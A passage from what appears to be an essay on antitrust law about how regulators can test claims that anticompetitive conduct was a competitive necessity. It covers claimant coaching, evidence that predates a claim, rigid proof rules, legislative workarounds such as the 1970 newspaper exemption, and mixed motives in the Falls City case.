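A more worrying problem is that claimants will learn what to say. Suppose sincere and pretextual claimants are equally common, and that at first 60 percent of sincere claimants and 10 percent of pretextual ones pass the test. A claimant who passes is then 86 percent likely to be sincere. If coaching raises the pretextual pass rate to 40 percent, that likelihood falls to 60 percent.

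Merger agencies already have to judge evidence that companies may have produced to support their case. They give much more weight to evidence of a merger's benefits if it predates their challenge, and they don't accept that a division is failing solely on the basis of management plans, which could have been written for the purpose. A board or regulator testing a claim of competitive necessity could likewise favor documents that predate the claim, and pick a few claims at random to check in much greater depth.

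Rigid proof requirements make it easier to coach claimants. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States*, objected that a failed attempt to sell a newspaper isn't the only possible proof that nobody would buy it. A rule that requires such an attempt can defeat an honest owner who has other good evidence, and a dishonest owner can satisfy it with a halfhearted attempt to sell. The questions should therefore stay the same from case to case, but claimants should be free to answer them with different kinds of evidence.

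Claimants who can't meet the standard of proof may try to change the law. Phillips reports in *The Joint Newspaper Operating Case* that 42 newspapers in 21 cities were in a position similar to that of the Tucson papers. A senator introduced a bill to exempt joint operating agreements while the case was pending, and Congress passed an exemption in 1970, the year after the newspapers lost.

Finally, motives are usually mixed. The brewer in the Falls City case charged its Indiana distributor more than its Kentucky distributor, partly to increase its profits. The Supreme Court held that this didn't rule out the defense, because a company can want more money and also be responding honestly to a competitor. The eight questions mostly avoid the problem because they concern effects. Where motives do matter, it is often possible to separate the amounts involved. The developer in the example could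 blame its rival for only $180 million of the $240 million, even if it wanted all of it.
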